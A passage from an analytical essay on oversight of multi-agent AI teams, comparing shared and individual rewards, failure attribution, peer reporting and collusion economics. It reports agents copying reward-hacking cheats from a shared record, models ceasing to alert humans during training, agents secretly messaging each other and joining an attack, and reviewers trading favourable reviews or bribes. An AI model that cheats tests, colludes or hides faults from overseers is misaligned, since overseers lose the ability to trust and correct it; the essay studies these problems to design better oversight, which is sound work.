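| Player 2's fault | Soups with standard instructions | Soups with stronger instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Broke its promises | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Took over others' jobs | 5.0 | 6.5 |
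| Misplaced ingredients | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The stronger instructions reduced the output of fault-free teams by 3.0 soups, or 37.5%, because agents treated ordinary delays as somebody's failure and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused. In teams with an agent that misplaced ingredients, the instructions raised output by 2.1 soups. On these figures, they would be worthwhile only if more than 59% of teams had such an agent.

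Even that gain is doubtful. Over the full 90 episodes with standard instructions, teams with the same fault averaged 4.7 soups, almost as many as the 4.8 that teams served with stronger instructions. The paper doesn't explain why the average is only 2.7 in the smaller comparison. The loss in fault-free teams is less doubtful, since it would still be about a third if measured from the 90-episode average of 7.4.

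Talking was also unusually disruptive in the kitchen, because work continued while agents wrote. A coding team can pause to review a teammate's file, so accusations might harm its work less. Every team had the same goal of serving soups, so the experiment can't show whether agents with individual rewards would have watched each other less or covered for Player 2 less often.

### How cheating spreads through a shared record

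In the kitchen, agents that saw a fault tried to correct it or work around it. Agents may also copy a fault they see. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, in which agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the test, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating.

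Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before anyone had seen a teammate's work. Agents in teams were also told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, so the difference doesn't by itself show that being in a team makes agents dishonest. A further experiment separated the effect of being in a team from the effect of that instruction.

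| Setting, with no teammates' work to see | Told how acceptance works? | Cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, first experiment | No | 7% |
| Team, second experiment | Yes | 33% |
| Alone, third experiment | Yes | 44% |
| Team, third experiment | No | 6% |

The sentence explains the gap. Without it, agents in teams cheated about as rarely as agents working alone, and with it, even agents working alone often cheated.

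Being in a team affected cheating once the agents could see one another's work. After each round, every agent could open a shared record of its teammates' submitted code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment Vaid planted the entries himself, which rules out the explanation that some problems led every agent to cheat. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

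Catching the cheat only partly prevented copying. An AI reviewer approved only 1 cheat out of 172, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still copied it. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission and learn the method from the code. Both explanations fit the results, since agents copied accepted cheats most but also copied many rejected ones.

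Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. The cheating rate was 11% in the round after one cheater was planted and 30% three rounds later. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

Warnings from teammates reduced cheating if they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning in the team chat, the number fell to 12, and after two warnings, to 2. But if the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A note from an honest agent in the record instead of the chat had almost no effect.

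These results complicate the economic case for letting colleagues see each other's work. Visibility made slow cashiers work faster, but most of these agents learned to cheat from it. It can also make comparisons of individual records misleading. Honest code failed the faulty test, so in a team where most members had copied the cheat, the honest agents would have looked like the faulty ones. An overseer could keep complete records for itself and show teammates only work that has passed hidden tests. Vaid recommends running such tests before accepting any work, but he did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops cheating from spreading.

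Like the kitchen experiment, this one did not compare reward rules. The record marked each agent's own submission as accepted or rejected, which resembles an individual reward. Cheating might have spread more or less if the record had labeled the team's work as a whole.

### Automatic failure attribution

An overseer can ask another language model, instead of relying on teammates, to read the log of a failed run and identify which agent made the mistake and at which step. Researchers call this automatic failure attribution. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that it is needed because an agent can carry on after a failure and deliver a wrong result, whereas an ordinary program usually stops with an error message at the point of failure.

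Researchers usually look for the decisive step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats a step, and the agent that took it, as candidates if correcting that step and letting the run continue from there would remove the failure. Several steps may qualify, and researchers commonly choose the earliest. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that human judgements of the decisive step are expensive and often ambiguous, so some of a model's apparent errors in identifying it may be reasonable disagreements.

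*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent models on Who&When, a standard collection of logs from failed runs. The shorter logs average 9 steps and the longer ones 29.

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
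| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The models named the right agent more often than the right step. Naming the agent is easier because one agent may take many steps. Even Qwen 0.5B, a very small model, named the right agent in 41% of the short logs, so a score of 60% is less impressive than it might seem. Judging by the percentages, the researchers tested only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. With 28 logs, a score of 82% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the ranking of the best models means little.

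Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models. The classifiers identified the decisive step far more often than the models did when prompted. On the short logs, the classifier for a 7-billion-parameter model was right 48% of the time, compared with 14% for the best prompt. The researchers infer that models encode more about the failure than they express. That may be true, but the classifiers were trained on labelled failures and the prompted models weren't, which may explain some of the difference.

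Who&When contains 184 runs, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that every one of them failed. The scores therefore measure how well a model names the faulty agent once someone else has noticed a failure. They don't show how often a model would accuse a member of a healthy team, the mistake that did so much harm in the kitchen.

At these rates, an overseer who removed an agent based on one verdict would often remove the wrong agent. The verdict is more useful for suggesting where to look. *CoLFA* (2026), which compares a new attribution method with ten older ones, also counts how many guesses fall within five steps of the true error. A guess that close could save the overseer from reading hundreds of steps, and the overseer could then check the suspected steps by rerunning them.

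## Telling the overseer

A teammate that has already seen a fault could spare the overseer most of this searching by reporting it. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, warn that a shared reward can train a team to stay silent instead. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A report lowers the team's reward, for example because the overseer then rejects the work.
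2. The reporter's own reward falls with the team's.
3. If nobody reports the problem, the overseer may never find it.
4. Each member does whatever earns it the most reward.

When all four hold, members keep quiet without anyone having to propose a cover-up.

### Repairing a fault or hiding it

Suppose every member of a team receives a reward of 100 if the overseer accepts the team's work, and one member notices a fault in a teammate's part. If nobody discloses the fault, the overseer finds it 30% of the time and rejects the work, so every member gets 0. Hiding the fault therefore earns each member 70 on average.

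If the member can repair the fault by giving up 10 of its reward, it ends up with 90, so it makes the repair. If nobody can repair the fault, an honest report earns 0 and silence still earns 70, so the member will hide the fault unless a verified report earns it more than 70. The same shared reward can therefore encourage a team to repair some faults and conceal others.

Now suppose the overseer judges each part separately and uses individual rewards. A member whose own part is sound gets 100 whatever happens to its teammate. It loses nothing by reporting, so even a small payment makes reporting worthwhile, but it has no reason to spend 10 on the repair. The table shows how much each action changes the member's expected reward compared with doing nothing.

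| Weight on the team's reward | Repairing the fault | Reporting a fault that nobody can repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual) | −10 | 0 |
| 0.4 (mixed) | +2 | −28 |
| 1 (shared) | +20 | −70 |

Individual rewards do less to encourage confessions, because the agent that wrote the faulty part loses an average of 70 by admitting it under either rule.

The figures also depend on each member receiving the full 100. If four members split the 100 equally, hiding the fault earns each of them 17.5, while the member that repairs it nets only 15, so members hide even a repairable fault. Better testing helps in every case. If the overseer found 60% of hidden faults, hiding one would earn 40 in the original example, so a member would spend up to 60 on a repair and would report for any payment above 40.

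### How much to pay for a report

The reward for reporting a fault can be too large as well as too small. If a verified report earned 110 under the shared reward, a member could gain 10 by planting a fault and then reporting it. The reward for reporting must be above 70 so that honest witnesses report, and below 100 so that sound work remains the better choice. At a sharing weight of 0.4, the range is 28 to 40.

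When members are rewarded individually, any reward for reporting faults, however small, can encourage them to cause faults. A member that secretly breaks a teammate's part loses nothing by it and gains the reward for reporting the damage. An overseer who rewards reports in this setting therefore also needs records of who introduced each fault.

Another option is to leave the team's reward unchanged when a member reports a fault. Casheekar and Tangirala describe two recent methods that train language models to disclose their own misbehaviour, and neither cancels the reported work. In one, confession training, the model earns a separate bonus for an honest confession and keeps the reward for its main answer. In the example, the team would keep the 70 that a hidden fault earns on average and gain a little more for confessing. Confessing would then earn more than silence but less than sound work.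 Outside training, though, the overseer would want to reject the faulty work, and a model that could tell it was no longer in training might stop confessing.

An overseer could also punish agents for hiding a fault. If the chance of discovery is 30%, the penalty must exceed 233, on top of the lost reward, to make hiding the fault worse for them than reporting it. Such a penalty is easy to impose in training, but not in a firm.

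Moral qualms may also make people reluctant to report a peer. The economist Fiorin notes that denouncing a peer to an authority is morally controversial, so a payment that covers the lost money may not be enough. A language model trained on human writing could have picked up some of this reluctance.

### When a report exposes the witness

When agents are rewarded individually, an agent can report a problem without losing reward only if it didn't contribute to the problem. For example, a tester that approved a faulty component can't report the fault without revealing its own mistake.

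Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, puts this kind of exposure at the centre of a model of British hospitals. Public inquiries there have found about once a decade that managers ignored warnings and punished the people who gave them, despite laws that protect whistleblowers. In the model, one member of staff reports a problem. Each colleague forms a slightly different impression of how serious it is and decides whether to back the report, and management accepts the report only if enough of them do. A colleague backs it if the problem seems more serious than

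cutoff = [k + h + D × s/(1 − s)] / B.

Here k is the trouble of giving evidence, and h is the expected harm from having one's own conduct examined. s is the share of colleagues whose support management requires. D is how much better off a colleague is for keeping quiet than for backing the report if management rejects it. B is the credit, per unit of seriousness, for backing a report that management accepts.

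If k = 1, h = 3, D = 2, s = 0.5 and B = 1, the cutoff is 6. Protecting the original whistleblower from dismissal changes none of these terms, so it can increase the number of reports without increasing the number accepted. An amnesty for witnesses removes h and lowers the cutoff to 3. Ercole borrows the idea from competition law, which spares the first member of a price-fixing cartel who cooperates.

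An overseer of AI agents can grant such an amnesty by leaving the witness's individual reward unchanged. Flat credit has a similar effect, because a tester that reveals its own mistake loses no more than its teammates do. But a tester sure of an amnesty has less reason to test carefully.

Ercole also shows how poor records can discredit future reports. Suppose that 80% of reports are genuine in a reliable organisation and 20% in an unreliable one, and that everyone believes managers investigate half of all reports. Managers then record 60% of reports as "unsubstantiated" in the reliable organisation and 90% in the unreliable one. A new manager who reads such an entry should multiply the odds that the organisation is reliable by two thirds, even if the previous manager never looked into the report. After five entries, the odds have fallen by 87%. Successive AI overseers who share a log could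 make the same inference, unless the log showed which reports somebody had checked.

Much of this theory relies on careers and reputations, which AI agents may not have. It applies to these agents mainly when a report would lower the witness's own training reward.

### Reporting colleagues who cost the team money

*Profit Sharing and Peer Reporting* directly tested how shared pay affects reporting, with 264 students. Each group had a manager and three workers, who chose an effort level from 1 to 8 in each of ten rounds. A unit of effort cost the worker 5 and raised the firm's profits by 25. Some workers earned only a fixed wage, and others also received 12% of the profits. In half of the groups, workers could pay 5 to tell the manager that a colleague had made little effort. Without a report, the manager had only an unreliable signal of who was shirking.

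Among workers who made the same effort, those in profit-sharing groups received about 0.3 more reports per round, out of a possible 2. Managers relied heavily on the reports, fining 23% of workers with no reports, 61% of those with one and 91% of those with two. In groups that allowed reporting, average effort was 2.8 with fixed wages and 4.9 with shared profits.

Sharing encouraged reporting here because the first premise of the silence argument did not hold. Each unit of effort that a shirker withheld cost every colleague 3, and the group lost no profits when someone reported the shirker. A purely selfish worker would still have lost money by reporting, because of the fee, so the researchers attribute the reporting to a wish to retaliate. The experiment is good evidence that people who share rewards will report a colleague who lowers those rewards. It did not test whether they would report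 a fault if everyone would lose their reward as a result.

No experiment with AI agents appears to have varied only the reward rule and measured how often agents report to the overseer. A clean test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with a working channel to the overseer and some faults that nobody can repair. One copy would receive shared rewards and the other individual rewards. A third copy, whose reports didn't affect its reward, would show whether agents stop reporting because training penalises reports or only because it doesn't reward them.

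### How Avalon-M1's reporting changed during training

The most detailed evidence on AI teams comes from Zarov and colleagues. They tested ten saved versions of Avalon-M1-Mini, from training step 50 to step 200, running each version 30 times in each of three scenarios.

- In the takeover scenario, eight agents could revoke a human committee's control. They could also take their concerns to an independent inspector-general.
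- In the whistleblowing scenario, agents playing engineers came under pressure to sign a doctored safety report. They could tell a regulator about it.
- In the cyberattack scenario, other agents pressed the model to join an attack on a simulated company in order to get credit for an unsolvable task. It could alert the human evaluators.

| Scenario | Did agents do the harmful thing? | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting later |
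|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | None of 2,400 agents | 100% of runs | At most 7% from step 100 |
| Whistleblowing | At most 1% of engineers in any version | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |
| Cyberattack | No runs | 77% of runs | 20% at step 100, 0–3% from step 150 |

The agents almost never did anything harmful, but in two of the three scenarios they nearly stopped telling humans about the danger, even though they still noticed it. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluators in 97–100% of runs up to step 180, but in only 70% at step 200. A different model applied the pressure in the last three versions, so those results are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. In the whistleblowing scenario, reporting fell by almost half and then recovered, and the difference between steps 50 and 200 could be due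 to chance.

Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not isolate the cause or train a version with individual rewards. The silence argument fits these results less well than it may seem to, because it depends on reports reducing the team's reward, and the researchers suggest that the agents had no way to report to outsiders during training. If so, they could not have lost reward by reporting. They may instead have learned to handle every problem inside the team, which individual rewards could also have taught them. The recovery in the whistleblowing scenario also counts against the idea that more training on a shared reward always reduces reporting.

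### Agents that stay silent or report for other reasons

An incident in July 2026 shows that agents can stay silent without a shared reward. Casheekar and Tangirala describe how agents from several OpenAI models, which were supposed to work in isolation on cybersecurity tests, found a way to leave one another messages. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Some refused to take part. The evaluation organisation METR later reviewed transcripts and found no agent that had tried to alert a human. A shared reward would have given the agents another reason to keep quiet, but they had separate tasks and no team reward to protect.

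Some agents in a group of 100 working on mathematical conjectures, also described by Casheekar and Tangirala, complained about teammates' fraudulent proofs. Credit for each conjecture went to the first proof that an automatic checker accepted, so a fraudulent proof that passed kept the other agents from earning it. But nobody was monitoring the complaints channel, and the fraud continued.

Whether an agent reports cheating can depend more on which model it is than on its incentives. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed agents in teams with a cheating peer and told some of them to expect an auditor. Of those agents, 31% mentioned the cheating in their final report, compared with 29% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Opus mentioned it in 90% of reports without the warning and 97% with it, and Claude Sonnet in 87% either way. The other models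 did so in no more than 20%. This is strong evidence against assuming that every agent considers the reward before deciding whether to report. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after long training on a reward that falls when agents report cheating.

Agents may be more likely to report problems if they see teammates doing so, and to stay silent if their teammates do. This is an analogy from *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), which found that language-model agents tend to copy what they have seen their group do. Agents read a record of how two groups had shared points, then divided points themselves. Favouritism towards their own group almost disappeared on all fifteen OpenAI models tested when the record showed equal treatment, and the agents favoured outsiders when the record showed groups doing so. However, Chen measured gifts of points, not reporting, and in Vaid's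 experiments an honest agent's note in the shared record did almost nothing to stop cheating.

### Teaching a silent team to report

Making reports profitable may not be enough to change the behaviour of a team that has already learned to stay silent. In Casheekar and Tangirala's study, several agents witness each task, and any one of them can stop it by reporting it. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent about unsafe work. The agents all train on one team reward that includes the fines.

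Suppose the unsafe tasks are worth 100 to the team, each has four witnesses, and the expected fines come to 150 if everyone stays silent. The team then earns −50 if everyone stays silent and 0 if everyone reports. Suppose also that all the agents share one policy, and training lowers each agent's probability of silence from 100% to 99%. All four witnesses then stay silent 96.1% of the time (0.99 to the power 4), so the team loses 3.9 in completed tasks and saves only 1.5 in fines. Training therefore pushes the agents back towards silence, and favours reporting only once the probability of silence is below about 72%. Training alone would move a fully silent team towards reporting only if the expected fines exceeded 400, four times the value of the tasks.

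The researchers tested this with small neural networks in games with 64 agents, starting from teams that almost never reported. They counted a team as recovered if it completed fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones.

| How the agents chose | Teams that recovered, out of 48 | With eight times as many audits |
|---|---|---|
| One network, each agent choosing independently | 0 | 35 |
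| Witnesses of the same task in different networks | 9 | 44 |
| One network, all agents making the same choice | 48 | Not tested |

Making all the agents choose together solves the problem because the team then compares total silence directly with universal reporting, but the agents can't stop one task without stopping all the others. Where the auditor looked also mattered, since none of the teams with separate networks recovered when the researchers spread the same number of audits evenly over all the agents.

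The difficulty could well affect teams of language models, because they are often copies of one model. But the experiment was highly simplified. The auditor always knew which tasks were unsafe, and the agents only had to learn which of eight recurring situations called for a report. Like the studies of language models, the experiment did not compare shared with individual rewards.

The same arithmetic can protect a team that already reports. If each of four witnesses stays silent only 1% of the time, all four stay silent once in 100 million cases, so the team is almost never rewarded for hiding something and training has almost no chance to reinforce silence. The team has no such protection when only one agent has seen a fault, because it may collect the reward whenever that agent stays silent.

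## Collusion in the economics of monitoring

A lone witness has another reason to keep quiet if the member at fault can bribe it. Economists began modelling such bribes in the 1980s, starting with a supervisor who can sell a favourable report.

### Overseer, supervisor and worker

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985 working paper, published as an article in 1986) describes an organisation with three levels: an overseer, a supervisor and a worker. The overseer can't see how hard the worker chooses to work. The supervisor sees some evidence of it and reports to the overseer, who otherwise has only the results that everyone can see. In Tirole's example, an engineer inspects a sample of the pieces a worker has made. The overseer knows that the pieces arrived but not how many are faulty, so the engineer can report fewer faults than he found.

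If the overseer can observe every payment, a fixed wage is enough to make the engineer honest, because he gains nothing by lying. The overseer can then cut the worker's pay for each fault the engineer reports. But the engineer also gains nothing by telling the truth, so if hidden side deals are possible, a small bribe is enough to make him lie. He and the worker then do best to send whichever report brings in the most money and divide the gain. In this extreme case, the engineer's reports are worthless, and the overseer would be better off without him.

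The overseer can deter side deals in two ways. If some later result depends on quality, the overseer can tie the supervisor's pay to that result, as in Alchian and Demsetz's account, where the watcher keeps whatever remains after the team's wages. This works perfectly only if the supervisor doesn't mind risk. Otherwise, the overseer can pay for unfavourable reports. *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations* (Itoh, 1991) summarises Tirole's finding that the overseer can design such rewards to leave no profitable side deal, but still ends up worse off than if side deals were impossible.

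Tirole expected most hidden payments to be favours, not money. As evidence that supervisors protect workers, he cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly usually sided with their employees and told managers little. Tirole argues that long relationships make such coalitions easier to enforce, which could explain why organisations hire outside consultants, rotate civil servants and prefer impersonal rules to a supervisor's judgement.

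### What an honest report costs

A reward scheme leaves no profitable side deal if a report earns the supervisor more than the worker can afford to pay for silence. Suppose that exposing a fault lowers the team's total reward by L. The worker holds a fraction w of that reward and the supervisor a fraction q, and a bribe loses a fraction k of its value in transfer, as when a favour costs the giver more than it is worth to the receiver. The worker will give up at most wL, of which (1 − k)wL reaches the supervisor. By reporting, the supervisor forgoes the bribe and also loses qL. The reward R for a verified report must therefore satisfy

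R > qL + (1 − k)wL.

Suppose that exposing a fault reduces the team's reward by 100, that the worker receives half of the team's reward, and that bribes lose 20% of their value. The worker would pay up to 50 to keep the fault hidden, which is worth 40 to the supervisor. A supervisor with no share in the team's reward therefore needs a payment of more than 40 to report the fault. A supervisor with a quarter share also loses 25 by reporting, and so needs more than 65.

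| Value a bribe loses in transfer | Reward needed, no share | Reward needed, quarter share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 75 |
| 20% | 40 | 65 |
| 60% | 20 | 45 |
| 100% | 0 | 25 |

The extra 25 is the cost of paying the checker from the team's pool. Making bribes harder doesn't reduce it, because it comes from the checker's own stake. In the bottom row nobody can bribe anyone, but a checker with a share still has the same reason to stay silent as any member who shares the reward.

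An outside checker loses much of this advantage if the whole team can contribute to the bribe. The team would then offer a checker with no share up to 100, of which 80 would reach the checker, so the required reward is 80. If the checker has a quarter share, the other members hold 75, of which 60 would reach the checker, so the required reward is 25 + 60 = 85, only 5 more. But each member would prefer the others to pay the bribe, so the team would first have to overcome its own free-rider problem.

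In training, a reward of 65 costs the overseer no more money than one of 40. But a generous reward can make it worthwhile to create faults. The supervisor would have to send the worker 62.5 to compensate it for losing 50 through a deliberate fault. The two could profit from planting and reporting a fault if the reward exceeded 62.5 for a supervisor with no share, or 87.5 for one with a quarter share.

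A worker can also bribe the supervisor before an inspection. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a worker who pays the supervisor not to monitor. Suppose the worker knows its part is faulty, and an inspection would have a 30% chance of finding the fault and take the supervisor effort worth 5. The worker expects to lose 15 from the inspection, so it can offer a bribe worth 12. A supervisor with no share gains 17 by accepting, including the effort saved. A reward of 45 would stop the supervisor from hiding a fault it had found, but before the inspection that reward is worth only 13.5, less than the 17 from accepting the bribe, so the supervisor would agree not to look. The reward would have to exceed about 57 to prevent both deals.

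### When side deals help the overseer

Holmström and Milgrom (1990), in *Regulating trade among agents*, identified conditions under which an overseer gains from letting workers make private agreements. Such agreements can help by letting workers discipline each other and share risk. Itoh sets out their result alongside his own.

In the four-member team from the discussion of free riding, each member chose an effort of 0.25 when they shared output equally and acted separately. Suppose instead that they can see each other's effort and make binding promises. Together they receive the whole output, so their best agreement is for everyone to work at the efficient level of 1. The theorem about dividing output doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that members decide separately. Itoh argues that if members can make such agreements, an overseer who sees only the team's total may not need a supervisor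 to measure individual work.

Suppose two workers' output depends partly on luck, and each is paid 60% of what it produces. The overseer could instead pay each 30% of its own output and 30% of the other's. A worker deciding alone would then slow down, since an extra unit brings it half as much. But the pair still receives 60% of every extra unit, so if each can see the other's effort, they can agree to work as hard as before. Under shared pay, their good and bad luck partly cancel out, so workers who dislike risk will accept a lower average wage.

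Relative pay, the rival method, reduces a worker's pay when a colleague does well, because conditions were probably good for everybody. It works best when the workers' luck is highly correlated, whereas sharing works best when their luck is independent. For two identical workers, with incentives held constant, the variance of each worker's pay compares as follows.

| Correlation of luck | Individual pay | Relative pay | Shared pay with side deals |
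|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 94% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 36% | 90% |

When the correlation is below 0.5, the overseer does better with shared pay and side deals. Holmström and Milgrom proved that such a threshold exists, although the value of 0.5 depends on the workers being identical. As with mutual insurance, side deals help the overseer only if the workers can see each other's effort.

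Itoh and Tirole reach opposite conclusions because their overseers rely on different evidence. In Itoh's model the overseer measures output directly, so a pair that wants more pay has to produce more. In Tirole's example the supervisor's report is the only evidence of quality, and the pair can change the report more easily than the work. Two coding agents could be in either position. A private agreement about who does what may well improve the program if hidden tests determine their rewards, but if their rewards depend on reviews of each other's work, they could agree to exchange favourable reviews.

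The insurance argument does not apply to agents trained to maximise average reward, because they are indifferent to risk. The discipline argument might apply, since AI agents can often read everything a teammate has done. But it also requires agents to keep their promises, and Itoh concedes that his assumption that workers always do so is extreme.

### Letting one agent hire the other

An overseer who can't stop two agents from making deals can put one of them in charge of the other. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) studies an architect who draws up plans and a builder who can tell from the plans how hard the architect worked. Nobody else sees the builder's effort, and the overseer sees only whether the project succeeds. Neither agent has money of its own, so wages can't be negative and bribes have to come out of wages.

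Suppose that working hard costs each agent 10. The project succeeds 80% of the time if both work, 40% if only one does, and 20% if neither does. To make the builder work, the overseer must promise 25 for a success, which averages 20 when both work. If the builder reports honestly on the plans, the overseer can pay the architect only for good plans, at an average of 10, for a total of 30. But the builder's wage doesn't depend on the report, so an architect who has shirked can pay the builder for a favorable one. If the overseer stops using reports and pays both agents only for success, the architect also needs an average of 20, and the total rises to 40.

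The overseer can get back to 30 by hiring only the builder and paying it 37.5 if the project succeeds. The builder promises the architect 12.5 of this for good plans and keeps 25. After costs, the builder earns an average of 10, compared with 5 if it works alone and 7.5 if neither works. It is therefore in the builder's interest to pay for good plans, and there is no report for the architect to buy.

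This arrangement can be expensive when the architect's effort costs a lot and adds little. If that effort costs 20 and the project would succeed 60% of the time without it, the builder would rather save the architect's fee. The overseer would have to promise 100 for a success, an average payment of 80, compared with 40 if reports were honest. Baliga and Sjöström show that the architect can be the better contractor when its effort is costly and makes the builder's effort more productive. Drawing good plans then reduces what the architect has to pay the builder.

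An overseer training AI agents has more freedom because a training reward can be negative. The overseer can make a lead agent bear the full loss from a failure. Baliga and Sjöström show that this would solve the problem completely if the builder could afford the loss. The lead agent would still need a way to reward the others for good work, which flat credit doesn't provide.

The overseer could also deter bribes by keeping reports secret, since the architect has little reason to pay for a favourable report if it can't find out what the builder reported. Another option is to pay wages secretly and sometimes pay nothing, so that an agent that had promised a bribe could avoid paying it by falsely claiming to have received no wage. Baliga and Sjöström doubt that courts would enforce random wages, and secret reports fail if the overseer can press the builder to give whichever report saves money.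 Neither objection matters much for training rewards, but keeping reports secret could be difficult when agents can read each other's full working records.

### Fruit pickers who slowed down together

Individual pay doesn't prevent collusion if it depends on how colleagues perform. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (2005), by Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul, used personnel records from a British fruit farm that changed its pay scheme partway through a season. At first a picker's pay depended on how much she picked relative to the group average in her field. Later the farm paid a piece rate per kilogram.

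A simplified version of the first scheme shows how one picker's effort hurts the others. Suppose each of four pickers earns 10 times the ratio of her output to the group's average. If all of them pick 10 kilograms, each earns 10. If one picks 12, she earns 11.43 and the others drop to 9.52. The total stays at 40, so she gains what her colleagues lose. If all four pick only 5 kilograms, each still earns 10 for half the work.

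The average worker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates than under relative pay. Under relative pay, pickers held back most when they worked beside friends, and only when they could see one another. Comparing two parts of a season can't rule out every other change, but better weather or growing experience wouldn't explain why friends and visibility mattered. The effect of visibility makes the pickers' restraint look more like tacit collusion than simple kindness, since a picker who only wanted to spare her colleagues would have held back out of sight too.

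Friendship affects productivity even when one person's effort doesn't change another's pay. In *Social Incentives in the Workplace*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2009) found that workers on piece rates were more productive alongside friends who were abler than they were, and less productive alongside less able friends. Piece rates removed the financial reason to hold back, but some social pressure remained.

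A training procedure that compares teammates with the team's average resembles the farm's first scheme. If all of them do equally badly, none gets a worse signal than the rest. An overseer can avoid this by comparing agents with a fixed standard or with other teams that attempt the same task separately.

### Rewarding the first to confess

Competition authorities offer leniency to the first cartel member to confess, to make colluders distrust each other. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* gives the example of a cartel of European truck makers. MAN revealed it and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the European Commission fined the other companies a total of €2.93 billion in 2016. The paper proposes a similar rule for AI agents, with larger rewards for earlier confessions.

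Suppose two agents with individual rewards hide a fault. Each gains 30 if the fault stays hidden and loses 100 if the overseer finds it, which happens 10% of the time, so each gains 17 on average if both stay silent. The first agent to confess gets immunity, which leaves it with 0, and its partner loses 100. An agent that trusts its partner to stay silent will therefore stay silent too. If each is equally likely to be first when both confess, confessing becomes the better choice once the partner's chance of confessing exceeds about 25%. Immunity alone would lead agents that trust each other to confess only if the overseer found more than 23% of hidden faults. At the present rate of 10%, a bonus above 17 for confessing first would have the same effect.

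Sharing rewards undermines this scheme, because the agent that confesses also bears part of its partner's penalty. The table shows the smallest bonus that makes confession better than silence for an agent that trusts its partner, and the total the pair then receives.

| Sharing weight a | Bonus needed | Pair's total after one confesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual) | 17 | −83 |
| 0.5 (mixed) | 56 | −44 |
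| 1 (shared) | 134 | +34 |

With fully shared rewards, no bonus for confessing deters collusion. A bonus large enough to induce confession must leave each agent with more than the 17 it gets from silence, which already exceeds the 0 it gets from honest work. The two agents would then do best to hide a fault deliberately and confess. Leniency can therefore deter collusion only if enough of the partner's penalty stays with the partner.

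*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* warns that agents might take turns colluding and confessing even when rewards are individual. In its example, the agents gain from this if the confessor's bonus exceeds the partner's penalty of 100. The paper also describes a rule that the economist Banerjee proposed in 2023 for pricing algorithms. An authority guarantees a revenue to the first seller to abandon a high collusive price, in case its rivals retaliate with price cuts. The guarantee removes the fear of retaliation, so in theory all the sellers return to competitive prices and the authority never has to pay.

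Copies of one model may be harder to turn against each other. If both copies always make the same choice, they either both stay silent and earn 17 each, or both confess. With a bonus of 20, they earn an average of −40 each if both confess, because one gets the bonus and the other the penalty. Copies that expected to act alike would therefore stay silent, although each would gain by confessing if its choice were independent of the other's.

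### Deposits, false accusations and late reports

A reward for reporting can come from the colluders themselves. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, propose this for teams of robots and other AI agents that act in the physical world. Their scheme has these steps:

1. Every agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins and gets it back if it leaves without having broken the rules.
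2. An agent that wants to report collusion submits evidence anonymously, along with a second deposit of the same size.
3. The overseer watches whether the accused agents behave as the report predicted.
4. If they do, they lose their honesty deposits to the first agent that reported them. If they don't, the reporter loses its second deposit.

A group that took turns colluding and reporting would only pass its own money around, because the reward comes from the colluders' own deposits. A developer could also avoid a later fine by replacing the punished agent with a slightly altered copy, and deposits help with this because the overseer already holds the money.

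Liu and colleagues set the deposit at half the total profit from all the team's tasks, and claim that reporting then always beats colluding. Suppose there are 40 tasks, each with a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, so the deposit is 40. Two colluders who take over all the tasks earn 40 each, and either could earn the same by reporting the other. But if they secretly skip half of the work, each earns 70, so the deposit would have to be at least 70 for reporting to earn as much. The formula leaves out the costs that colluders save by shirking, even though the paper's definition of collusion includes them.

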